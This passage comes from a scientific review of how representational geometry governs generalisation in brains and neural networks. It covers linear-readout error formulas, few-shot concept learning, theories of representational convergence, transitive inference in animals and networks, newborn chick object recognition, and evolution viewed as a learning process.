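Raising any of the four quantities while the others stay fixed lowers the error. But *c* and *D* appear only in the term that shrinks as *p* grows, so they matter mainly when examples are few. No number of examples removes the error that comes from *f* and *s*. To see the difference, take 40 independent hidden variables of variance 1, each with its own neuron. We can then add noise of variance 0.5, either in 40 extra neurons or in the original 40. The formula gives these errors:

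| Examples | No noise | Noise in other neurons | Noise in the same neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| 400 | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The proof assumes that the activity and the hidden variables jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the numbers of neurons, variables and examples are all large and of similar size. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) found that the formula still worked with 80 neurons, 40 variables and very few examples. A more important restriction is that the formula doesn't cover out-of-distribution stimuli, although the tasks may be new.

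### Why the best code changes with experience

Wakhloo and colleagues also calculated which code makes the error smallest. It gives each independent hidden variable its own direction, at right angles to the others. How much activity should vary along each direction depends on the number of examples. If ωᵢ is the variance of a hidden variable and Σω is the total for all of them, the best neural variance for it is proportional to

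ωᵢ / (2*p*ωᵢ + πΣω).

Suppose there are 20 strong variables with variance 9 and 20 weak ones with variance 1.

| Examples | Neural variance of a strong variable relative to a weak one | Dimension of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 24 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 26 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 40 |

In an average task, a variable that hardly varies has little effect on the correct answer. A learner with few examples can't distinguish this small effect from coincidence, so it does better if the neural code compresses such variables. A learner with many examples can make use of them, but a Hebbian readout weights each variable by how much the neural activity varies with it, so it would give a compressed variable too little weight however many examples it had. With many examples, the best code therefore expands these variables until all variables have nearly equal variance.

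The second half of this explanation depends on the readout, because one that could rescale its inputs could correct for the compression itself. Wakhloo and colleagues suspect that other common readouts favour a similar expansion, but they proved this only for the Hebbian readout.

### Tests in networks, monkeys and rats

The researchers first tested the formula on a network they had trained on 500 random tasks with 40 hidden variables. They used the activity in each layer to teach a Hebbian readout 300 new tasks, and its errors closely matched the formula's predictions. The error hardly changed between neighbouring layers, although the geometry changed sharply. Each nonlinear step, which sets negative activity to zero, raised the dimension and lowered the correlation, and each linear step did the reverse.

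A harder test used a network that locates twelve points on a mouse's body in photographs. The coordinates of these points are far from Gaussian. The predicted errors were slightly off but still accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the actual errors.

Wakhloo and colleagues used existing recordings from two macaques viewing pictures of 64 objects in varying positions, sizes and angles. The electrodes covered 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 in inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later stage important for recognising objects. A typical task for the readout was to separate chairs on the left of the screen from chairs on the right. The formula accurately predicted the readout's errors, which fell from the raw pixels to V4 and again from V4 to IT. The largest geometric change was in *s*, which rose sharply in IT. However, each site can pick up several neurons, and recording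 quality may differ between areas, which could inflate that rise.

The theory also predicts how the geometry changes during learning. In the 2024 version of the paper, Wakhloo and colleagues followed a network like the first one through training. In its nonlinear layers, dimension rose and correlation fell, as they should in an optimal code. The rat data test the same prediction. Eight rats learned over eight sessions to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped maze, returning to the centre each time, while electrodes recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. The hidden variables were the rat's position and velocity. The readout's error fell as the rats improved, and it accounted for about half of the variation in their performance between sessions. This link is not strong evidence that the rats used such a readout, since anything that improves with practice would correlate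 with performance.

During the first four sessions, the total dimension fell and the correlation rose, the opposite of what the theory predicts for an optimal code. After session four, when performance had levelled off, both reversed and moved as predicted. Wakhloo and colleagues reason that the early code was far from optimal, which is plausible, but they divided the sessions this way after seeing the results. The dimension of the part of the activity that depends on position and velocity rose throughout learning. This finding is better supported because the 2024 version of the paper, which had no rat data, had already predicted it.

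Rajpal and Goodman report another similarity between networks and rats learning an alternating maze task. They measured how much better a compact summary of the activity predicts its own future than the separate units do. This measure fell and then rose as their network trained, and it followed a similar course in the rats' hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Many quantities fall and then rise, so this similarity is only weak evidence of a shared process.

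### Learning a concept from a few examples

Many concepts, such as "coati", don't correspond to a simple division along position or size. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, treat each concept as a cloud of points, one for every picture of a coati. Their learner averages the responses to *m* pictures of each of two new concepts and assigns the next picture to the nearer average, or prototype. The probability that it gets a picture of concept *a* wrong is the area of a standard bell curve beyond

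½ × [*S* + (*R*_b²/*R*_a² − 1)/*m*] / √(1/(*D*_a*m*) + *O*_b/*m* + *O*_a).

*S* is the squared distance between the clouds' centres, relative to the size of cloud *a*. *R*_a and *R*_b are the clouds' radii, and *D*_a is the dimension of cloud *a*. *O*_a and *O*_b measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centres.

If the clouds have equal radii, no variation along that line and an *S* of 0.5, the expression reduces to ¼√(*D*_a*m*). Sorscher and colleagues estimated dimensions of about 35 for an image network and 12 for macaque IT. With one example of each concept, the reduced expression gives errors of 7% and 19% respectively. Higher dimension helps because the distance from a new picture to a single example then varies less by chance.

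The term with the two radii explains why errors are more common for one concept than the other. When distinguishing two flowers, an image network recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos. With few examples, a learner can't detect that one concept varies more than the other, so it places the boundary too close to the centre of the more varied one.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, a network trained to classify 1,000 kinds of picture. They tested whether it could tell apart pairs drawn from 1,000 new kinds, without changing its weights. It averaged 98.6% correct with five examples of each kind and 92.0% with one. Before training, the same network scored about 56% with five. On a set of artificial pictures, five examples gave 84% accuracy using recordings from macaque IT and 69% using recordings from V4, compared with 93% for ResNet50 and 80%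 for the older network AlexNet. The formula predicted which pairs of concepts would be hard, both for the networks and for IT.

Sorscher and colleagues found that a high dimension helps a learner with few examples, whereas Wakhloo and colleagues found that the best code for few examples has a low dimension. The results are compatible because the two studies treat variation differently. In Sorscher's study, the variation among neural responses to coatis is a nuisance, and it does less harm when it spreads over many directions. In Wakhloo's tasks, even the weak variables could be signals, and spreading activity over more of them leaves less for the strong ones. Wakhloo and colleagues agree that a higher dimension helps if nothing else changes, but a real code can't raise its dimension without affecting the other quantities.

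High dimension makes new concepts easier to learn, but it also reduces the number of familiar objects that a linear readout can sort into two arbitrary classes (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024, *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*). That number is roughly (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D* per neuron, where *R* is the radius of each cloud relative to the distance between clouds and *D* is a related measure of dimension. With *R* = 1 and 1,000 neurons, the readout can sort about 200 objects when *D* is 10 and about 100 when *D* is 20.

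### Different routes to similar accuracy

Several quantities determine the error, so two systems can reach the same accuracy with different geometry, as Sorscher and colleagues found for brains and networks. In the networks, the clouds' dimension grew greatly in the early layers and shrank in the late ones. In macaques, it was lowest in V4, the area that corresponds to the layers where the networks' dimension peaked. The centres of the clouds were farther apart in V4, which compensated for the lower dimension.

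St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the same formula to brain scans of eight people who each viewed about 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The formula predicted the errors of a readout from the scans very well. To reduce noise, they based most of the later analysis on a network that predicts the scans, though the scans themselves gave similar results. From the pixels to the early visual areas, concepts became easier to separate because their centres moved apart, even though dimension fell. In image networks, the early layers made concepts easier to separate by raising dimension, and only the last layers worked like the cortex.

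St-Yves and colleagues did not find the late rise in dimension that Sorscher and colleagues had seen in macaques. This may be a difference between species, but the methods also differed. Each point in a brain scan pools many neurons, which probably lowers the measured dimension. In both studies, dimension falls between the earliest stage of the visual system and V4, but rises in the corresponding layers of networks. St-Yves and colleagues speculate that brains avoid high dimension because it can amplify random variation in neural responses, a kind of variation that networks don't have.

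In other cases the geometry does match. Practice makes people better at judging small differences in the tilt of a line or the direction of movement. *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models* (2025) reports that networks trained on such tasks improve mainly because their clouds of responses shrink, and that changes in human brain scans are consistent with this.

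Li and colleagues want to explain this geometry with a theory of how learning shapes it. In preliminary calculations for very wide networks that classify handwritten digits, the distance between clouds grew from layer to layer, and dimension rose and fell, much as in image networks. The theory may explain how the geometry changes through the networks, but it doesn't explain why it changes differently through the cortex.

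### Do brains and networks converge on the same representations?

Two systems can share a representation without having matching neurons. Even in one brain, the responses of individual neurons can drift over time while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Researchers therefore ask whether a simple transformation, such as a rotation, would turn one system's patterns of activity into the other's.

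Sorscher and colleagues took a language model that represents each word by a point, based on which words occur together in text. They aligned its points for 1,000 familiar concepts with the image model ResNet50's points for pictures of those concepts, just by rotating, shifting and rescaling the whole set. Neither model had learned from the other's data. The researchers then used the names of new concepts to predict where ResNet50 would place pictures of them. A classifier based on these predictions was right 93.4% of the time, slightly better than one that had seen a single picture of each concept.

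Findings like this have led some researchers to propose that all capable systems converge on the same representations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) calls this view Universality and argues against it. The best-known version of Universality is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that because there is one world, any system with enough data and capacity will approach the single best description of it. Supporters point out that networks with very different designs and training goals resemble both one another and the human brain. People, mice and various models also share detectors for edges at particular angles, which are an efficient way to represent natural images. On this view, differences between systems are mostly errors that will disappear as the systems improve.

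Bosch and colleagues propose that systems become alike only where they face similar constraints. They use the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an organism can sense and that matters to it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red, and its representations are no more or less correct than ours. A network's Umwelt consists of its architecture, data and training goal. Image networks learn from photographs that people took, and often from categories that people named, so their likeness to human brains may come from sharing a human Umwelt. The same may be true of Sorscher's language model, which learned from text that people wrote.

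The differences between systems follow a pattern, which random errors would not. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor to our three, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass. Experience with reading, cars or Pokémon can change brain areas. Most standard image networks rely on texture, while people rely more on overall shape.

The examples from animals are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than those from networks. The hypothesis is about what happens as capacity and data increase, and a moth has a tiny brain and receives different information from a person. Bosch and colleagues accept that more capacity and data could in theory make representations converge, but they doubt that a bigger brain and more data would give a bee human representations. In networks, capacity and data have already grown. Bosch and colleagues cite work showing that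 better performance doesn't necessarily make a model more like the brain, and that models which predict brain responses to natural scenes well can fail on artificial images. They also warn that the usual comparisons involve adjusting many parameters to fit a model to a brain, which can hide real differences.

The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute any likeness to shared constraints and any difference to separate ones. It also allows for some universal representations. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which constraints matter. Bosch and colleagues suggest training models with much more varied data, goals and architectures. It would favour the Umwelt hypothesis if large networks trained on echolocation came to resemble bat brains more than human brains, and Universality if they grew more similar to both as they improved.

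### What a successful formula leaves open

Brains and AI systems "appear to rely on similar geometric principles when they generalize accurately", according to *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, where Chung works. This is true in a limited sense. Wakhloo and colleagues' formula calculates how well a particular linear readout would do with any set of responses, however they arose. It works for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and can be applied even to raw pixels. Its success in both a monkey and a network shows that the Gaussian approximation is good enough for both, but not that they learned in the same way.

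The researchers also computed the readout themselves, rather than observing neurons in the monkeys' brains learning to separate chairs on the left from chairs on the right. Their results show what information a downstream neuron could extract, which limits what the animal could do with a linear readout but doesn't reveal what it does. In every data set, the Hebbian errors correlated strongly with those of another standard linear classifier, so the formula is informative about more than one readout. It is still unknown which quantities matter for nonlinear readouts.

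We can learn more about how a system learns from the separate quantities than from its total error. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, found that lazy learning increases the dimension of a network's activity, while rich learning can represent conflicting tasks on separate low-dimensional planes. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) makes a similar point about monkeys. They can perform equally well with different strategies, and we can sometimes tell which strategy they use from the geometry of activity in their prefrontal cortex.

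Even a shared geometric pattern may not come from learning. St-Yves and colleagues found that clouds whose centres were farther apart tended to have lower dimension, both across areas of the human brain and across layers of trained networks. Untrained networks showed the same relationship, so it is probably a general property of clouds in high-dimensional spaces.

Sorscher and colleagues suggest connecting geometry to behaviour by teaching people new visual concepts from a few pictures and comparing their mistakes with those the theory predicts from networks. The lopsided errors would be especially informative. If people mistook plumbagos for prairie gentians much more often than the reverse, they would share a specific weakness with the prototype learner. If not, they might be using what they know about how much other flowers vary.

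## Animals and networks on the same problem

To compare an animal with a network fairly, we need to know what each has learned from. That is impossible with most animals, but two kinds of experiment come close. In one, the animal learns an arbitrary order among items that it could not have learned earlier in its life. In the other, researchers control everything a chick sees from the time it hatches.

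### Choosing correctly on pairs never shown

If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, then Alice is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this transitive inference. Jean Piaget assumed that children could not manage it until about the age of seven, when they come to understand the rules of logic. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* points out that a child can pass this three-item test while ignoring Betty, because Alice is the taller one in every comparison she appears in and Carol is always the shorter. In 1971 Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso therefore used five rods, A to E in order of length, and trained children on the four neighbouring pairs. The informative test is B against D, since each was the longer rod in one training pair and the shorter in another.

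*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) cites studies in which monkeys, rats, fish and wasps pass tests of this kind. Animals and people also tend to do better when the two items are further apart in the order, a pattern called the symbolic distance effect. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, all four hens chose B over E more often than chance, but only two reliably chose B over D, and only one reliably chose C over E.

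A simple learner produces both effects. It keeps one number for each of five items, all starting at 0, and chooses the item with the higher number. In each trained pair, the winner's number should end up 1 higher than the loser's. After each round of the four pairs, the learner raises the winner's number in each pair by a tenth of that pair's remaining error and lowers the loser's by the same amount.

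| Rounds | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Very many | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the first round, B gains 0.1 for beating C and loses 0.1 to A. By the second round A leads B by 0.1, so the error on that pair is only 0.9 and B loses 0.09, while it still gains 0.1 from C. The order spreads inwards from the two ends in this way. After ten rounds B leads D by 0.43, although the two were never paired. By the end it leads D by 2 and E by 3, and random variation in the learner's responses is less likely to overturn a larger lead. Pairs that include an end item are also easier early on, another pattern that people and animals show. The learner never combines two premises to reach a conclusion.

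People may use a variant of this method. In four experiments with 145 people, Ciranka, Linde-Domingo and colleagues (2022) found that participants tended to update their opinion of only one item in each pair, either the winner or the loser (*Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations*). In simulations, this made new relations easier to infer.

### What simple value learning leaves out

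Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, looked for a case where learning from rewards would mislead. Before teaching macaques and people a list from A to G, they gave them a block of trials with only F and G, in which F earned many rewards. A learner that credited F with every reward should have kept overrating it, but both species learned the list. The error-correcting learner above would also learn it, because its values stop changing once F's value exceeds G's by 1. It would at first prefer F to new items, as people briefly did. Over many sessions, though, the macaques came to expect new items to rank above F, which a learner that starts every list from zero can't do.

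It also can't join two lists. Suppose it has learned A to D and E to H separately, giving the items in each list values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. It then learns that D beats E. This raises D to 0.5 and lowers E to −0.5, but wrongly leaves B tied with F and puts D above C. Monkeys and people can link lists after brief training on the connecting pair. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes networks that practised learning many lists until they could learn a new eight-item list within 30 trials. Training produced two strategies. Both handled a single list well but only one could link lists, so success on the standard test doesn't show which method was used. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports a similar variety of solutions in networks that had to hold the first item in memory,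 and people's behaviour was inconsistent with one intuitive class of these solutions.

### Why many networks rank items

Nobody gives an ordinary network one number per item, so its success needs a further explanation. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, found that it depends on how similarly the network represents different pairs. Let κₛ be the similarity between two identical pairs, κₒ the similarity between pairs that share one item in the same position, and κ_d the similarity between pairs that share none. The conjunctivity factor is

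α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d)/(κₛ − κ_d).

If the network represents a pair by adding together one pattern for each item, α is 0, and sharing one item raises the similarity between two pairs half as much as sharing both. If every pair has its own unrelated pattern, α is 1. A typical network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights has an α of about 0.15.

When α is between 0 and 1, the network can fit the training pairs either through item values or by memorising each pair. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Squaring penalises one large weight more than several small ones, so the cheapest solution divides the work between the two methods. The part that uses item values carries over to new pairs. If the network fits the training pairs exactly, the value of item *j* in a list of *n* is

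*r*ⱼ = sinh((*m* − *j*)λ) / [sinh(*m*λ) − sinh((*m* − 1)λ)],

where *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 and cosh λ = 1/(1 − α). The output for a new pair is the difference between the two values, and a positive output is correct. For seven items, the formula gives:

| Pair | α = 0 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B and E | 3 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0 |
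| B and F | 4 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0 |

The network chooses correctly on every new pair unless α is exactly 1, and its margin for the correct item grows with the distance between the two items in the order. When α is 0.15, the margin is larger for trained neighbours than for the pair B and D. Animals also sometimes show this exception to the distance effect.

The theory covers lazy learning, in which a network's hidden representations stay fixed. Rich learning, in which the network forms new representations, generalised better than lazy learning in the plant experiment by Holton and colleagues. Here Lippl and colleagues found the opposite, with rich networks generalising poorly and behaving unlike living subjects. Rich networks also keep their weights small, but for them this includes the weights in the hidden layer. The solution with the smallest weights then encodes the trained relations locally,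 without a common ranking. So a network that forms new representations doesn't necessarily find the structure that people find.

### Exceptions to the order

Real rankings often contain loops. In poker, for example, one starting hand may be favoured over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Cheng and Lippl extended the theory to lists with one such loop. In their main example, the learner sees the neighbouring pairs from A to I and also learns that F beats D. It should memorise the loop of D, E and F but still infer that C beats G. The table gives the item values when the learner fits the training pairs as closely as its representation allows.

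| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

With α at 0, the learner has only item values, and no set of values can put D above E, E above F and F above D, so it ties all three. With α at 0.15, it memorises the loop and still puts C above G. But D has lost two of its three comparisons and F has won two, so their values swap order and the values of their neighbours shift with them. At 0.5 this effect is strong enough to put G above C, with the switch happening at an α of one third. Without the exception, the same learner would never make a systematic mistake on a new pair.

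Regularisation, in this case a penalty on large weights, worsens performance. It usually helps a learner with new cases from the same source, but here it weakens the memory for particular pairs, so the learner relies more on the distorted ranking. The learner first goes wrong on the training pairs D–E and E–F, which follow the general order, while still getting the exception right.

Cheng and Lippl then trained four language models, with between one and four billion parameters, on invented hierarchies of sports teams and on poker hands. When the hierarchy contained no exception, the models inferred the untrained relations and mostly did better on distant pairs of teams. When it contained one, they stayed reliable within A to C and within G to I, but some scored below 50% on pairs that spanned the loop. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, a stronger penalty produced the predicted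 errors. A popular method that adds small trainable matrices to the network followed the theory less closely. Their earlier *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (2025) sets out predictions for people and animals, including that an exception should make the whole list harder and raise the apparent rank of later items inside the loop. These predictions would provide a stronger test than ordinary transitive inference, which many kinds of learner pass.

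The theory also doesn't explain why animals and people rank things so readily. Cheng and Lippl cite work in which animals formed an order even when the feedback was random. People in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* saw the same few comparisons but built different rankings, each stable and internally consistent. People may have inherited this tendency to rank or learned it from a lifetime of seeing ordered things, and an experiment on adults can't easily separate the two.

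### Raising chicks and networks with one object

Experiments on newborn chicks allow more control because chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent. Justin Wood's laboratory can therefore raise them alone in chambers where the only objects are pictures on two screens. In a 2013 experiment, Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and showed each one a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60° for a week. Chicks imprint on the object and try to stay near it. In the second week, the object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. Wood tested 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time by its own object. The chicks succeeded across the new views, even when the unfamiliar object's picture was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen in the first week.

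*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) called this "one-shot" learning and contrasted it with the thousands or millions of labelled pictures that networks usually need. But one object can supply many pictures. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded pictures from a camera moving around inside it. They trained networks on 10,000 of these pictures without labels, using five standard methods. The networks scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on new views, where guessing would give 50%.

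Transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of how pictures are laid out, learned the task too. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood trained them on 80,000 pictures to produce similar representations of views less than a third of a second apart. Transformers of every size matched or beat the chicks, although the smallest scored lower than the others. The paper concludes that transformers do not need more data than newborn brains, based partly on a rough estimate that a visual system learns from ten images a second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time would receive about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week.

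However, the networks went through their pictures 100 times, so those trained on 80,000 pictures had 8 million presentations, and those trained on 10,000 had 1 million. Depending on the experiment, the networks had either more practice than the chicks or less. These results are good evidence that the networks and chicks don't differ in efficiency by many orders of magnitude on this task, but they can't establish which is more efficient.

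Unlike the chicks, the networks also had help from labels at the test. Researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its responses, using labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. When they trained the classifier on only one range, scores fell but stayed well above chance. In a stricter test without labels, Pandey, Lee and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object and checked whether it made larger errors on the other object. It did for the convolutional network (a design that scans for the same local features all over a picture) and for three of four transformers, though this result is an average difference in error, not a count of correct choices.

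Artificial agents that had to act for themselves did far worse. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) raised agents in virtual chambers and measured what they approached, as Wood had with the chicks. Only some of the agents imprinted. Recognition across views developed in 87% of the chicks but 5% of the agents. Pictures from the chamber may therefore contain enough information for a network to recognise the object, but the network may still lack whatever leads a chick to seek the object out and use what it has learned.

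### The objection from inherited structure

Evolution has already shaped a chick's brain, so giving a chick and a new network the same experience does not give them the same training. The networks also start with built-in structure, because engineers designed their layers and training goals. Pandey, Lee and colleagues measured how much this contributed.

| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
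|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from nearby moments | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of pictures | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of pictures | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network could do most of the task before any training. Similar final scores can therefore come from very different mixtures of built-in structure and learning, so we can't tell from a chick's score alone how much of its ability was learned.

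Some of a chick's starting structure may come from experience. Before hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of such waves, simulated with settings taken from chicks. Early layers became sensitive to the angle of edges, while later layers became sensitive to shape and drew on wider areas of the image, as in newborn visual systems. None of this happened when the researchers shuffled the order of the images.

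They conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. This goes further than the evidence, because showing that waves are enough for a transformer doesn't show that chicks depend on them. Genes also build the retina that produces the waves. The training goal, which treats views close together in time as alike, is itself a strong and well-chosen bias that somebody had to supply.

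The comparisons undermine one argument for innate knowledge. In 2013, Wood inferred from how quickly the chicks learned that newborn brains have inherent machinery for recognising objects from any angle. The simulations show that a more general learner can acquire this ability from the experience available in the chamber, and Wood and his co-authors have withdrawn the inference. They now propose that chicks inherit a general system for learning from sequences of views.

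Changing what the learners experience gives better evidence of how they resemble each other than comparing their scores does. Chicks raised with objects that move jerkily fail to recognise them from new angles, and the transformers similarly failed to develop their newborn-like organisation when the waves were shuffled. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood report the same pattern in transformers in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*. Chicks in different rearing conditions start with much the same inheritance, so the differences between them must come from what they saw.

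## Evolution as a learner that generalises

The chick experiments do not settle how much of a newborn's ability comes from its ancestors. Some biologists and computer scientists argue that the evolution of such abilities was itself a form of learning. In their account, past environments are the training data, new environments are the test, and the connections of a gene regulatory network are the adjustable parameters. In such a network, the products of some genes switch other genes on or off.

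In evolution, generalisation can mean two things. An organism may cope with new conditions straight away, as an image classifier may with a new photograph. Or it may do badly at first, but its descendants adapt in unusually few generations. Biologists call this second ability evolvability. It is closer to transfer between tasks, and most of the evidence concerns it.

### What selection can and cannot learn

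In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which behaviours selection can produce without an enormous population or number of generations. For example, a cell might need to make a certain protein under some conditions and not others. Each condition is a combination of *n* yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 20 other proteins is present, and an ideal rule gives the best response to every combination. The cell's circuit gains a point when it agrees with the ideal rule and loses one when it disagrees. Its score is the average over the conditions the cell encounters, so the score lies between −1 and 1.

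In each generation, the population tries a limited number of mutant circuits, scoring them on a limited number of experiences. If any score clearly higher than the old circuit, one of those replaces it. Otherwise, a circuit that scores about the same does. Valiant calls a family of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to a perfect score from any starting circuit, using resources that grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*².

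Rules such as "make the protein if A and B are both present" are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. An always-on circuit scores −0.5, one that responds to A alone scores 0.5, and the full rule scores 1, so each step towards the full rule raises the score. Odd-number rules, like the one that people found hard to learn, are not evolvable. Suppose the cell should make the protein when an odd number of ten particular proteins are present. A circuit that applies the odd-number rule to only nine of them scores 0, the same as an always-on circuit.

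Changing the circuit's design doesn't help. With 20 inputs there are about a million odd-number rules, and the squares of any circuit's scores on all these rules add up to 1. A circuit can therefore score 0.1 or more on at most 100 of them, so for most rules selection has almost no differences in fitness to act on. Other algorithms can learn these rules because they can examine individual cases, whereas selection in this model responds only to total fitness.

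Feldman proved in 2008 that evolution, as Valiant defines it, is exactly as powerful as a learner that is told only how well its guesses correlate, on average, with the right answers. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) restates the theorems. This is the firmest support for the claim that evolution learns, but it covers only in-distribution generalisation. Valiant points out that a change in the mix of conditions can lower an organism's score. In 2009, no one knew whether any significant family of rules was evolvable under every mix of conditions.

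### Learning which traits go together

Watson and Szathmáry propose more broadly that learning theory might explain several puzzles about evolution, including how lineages become more evolvable. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives limb length as an example. If the length of each limb varies separately, a taller animal needs several mutations, and animals with only some of them may be worse off than before. A single mutation can make the animal taller if its limbs vary together.

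Selection can create such links without foresight. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, a mutation that ties two genes together gives an immediate advantage if the current environment favours both of their effects. Over many generations, links should therefore build up between traits that selection has often favoured together. Similarly, in a common account of learning in the brain, neurons that are active at the same time strengthen their connection. In both cases, the system stores which things go together and can use this to produce new combinations.

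### Populations with changing goals

In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) tested whether a history of varied environments makes a population more evolvable. They simulated 5,000 electronic circuits, each with four inputs (*x*, *y*, *w* and *z*), one output and up to twelve logic gates. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. One goal was to output 1 if *x* and *y* differ or *w* and *z* differ.

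Some populations had the same goal for 100,000 generations, while others had a goal that changed by one part every 20 generations. For example, "*x* and *y* differ" might become "*x* and *y* are the same" while the rest of the goal stayed as it was. In a second model, 500 molecules of RNA evolved towards a cloverleaf shape, and each change of goal opened or closed one of its loops.

When an earlier goal returned, populations that had evolved under changing goals often met it within one generation, with one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved for one goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a new one. In a more important test, Parter and colleagues set goals that were new to both kinds of population, mixed the two kinds in equal numbers and recorded whose descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal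 populations won about 75% of the contests between circuits and 68% of those between RNA molecules. When one part of the goal was itself new, they won about 70% of the circuit contests but had no clear advantage in the RNA contests. When the goal was a random function, each side won about half the time.

The circuits that had evolved under changing goals had a separate module for each part of the goal, so a mutation in one module had little effect on the others (0.01 on a scale of change in output, compared with 0.04 in circuits that had evolved for one goal). A single mutation at one of a few positions in the genome could also switch a whole module from one known function to another. The populations with changing goals were less genetically diverse than the others, so their faster adaptation was not due to some members already happening to suit the new goal.

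Circuits with this readiness used more gates than their current goal required. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and penalised circuits with more than ten gates, most of the readiness disappeared within a few tens of generations.

### Overfitting the past

Kouvaris and colleagues used a model closer to real development and looked for the mistakes that learning theory predicts. In their model, a simulated gene network turns a starting pattern of gene activity into an insect-like body with four parts, such as front wings and antennae. Each part has two useful states, for example present or absent, and many useless ones. They defined a family of eight bodies that combine useful states, and let selection favour three of them in turn. They then started the evolved network from thousands of random patterns of gene activity to see which bodies it tended to produce. A network that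 had learned the family's structure would produce all eight.

The result depended on how long each environment lasted. Each run in the table took 24 million generations.

| Generations before the environment changed | Bodies that the evolved network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three |
| 40,000 | All three, and occasionally three new members of the family |
| 2,000,000 | Only the first two |
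| 4,000,000 | Only the first |

No rate of change led the network to produce all eight bodies in the family. At an intermediate rate, the network first improved on both the three past bodies and the whole family. It then kept improving on the past bodies but got worse on the family, which is overfitting. Kouvaris and colleagues tried three conditions that correspond to standard remedies for overfitting in machine learning.

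The first was random noise in what the environment favoured. This slowed the overfitting but didn't prevent it in the long run. The second was a fitness cost that grew with the square of each connection's strength, which stopped the network from getting worse, much as ending training early would. The third was a cost proportional to each connection's strength, and with it the network produced all eight bodies.

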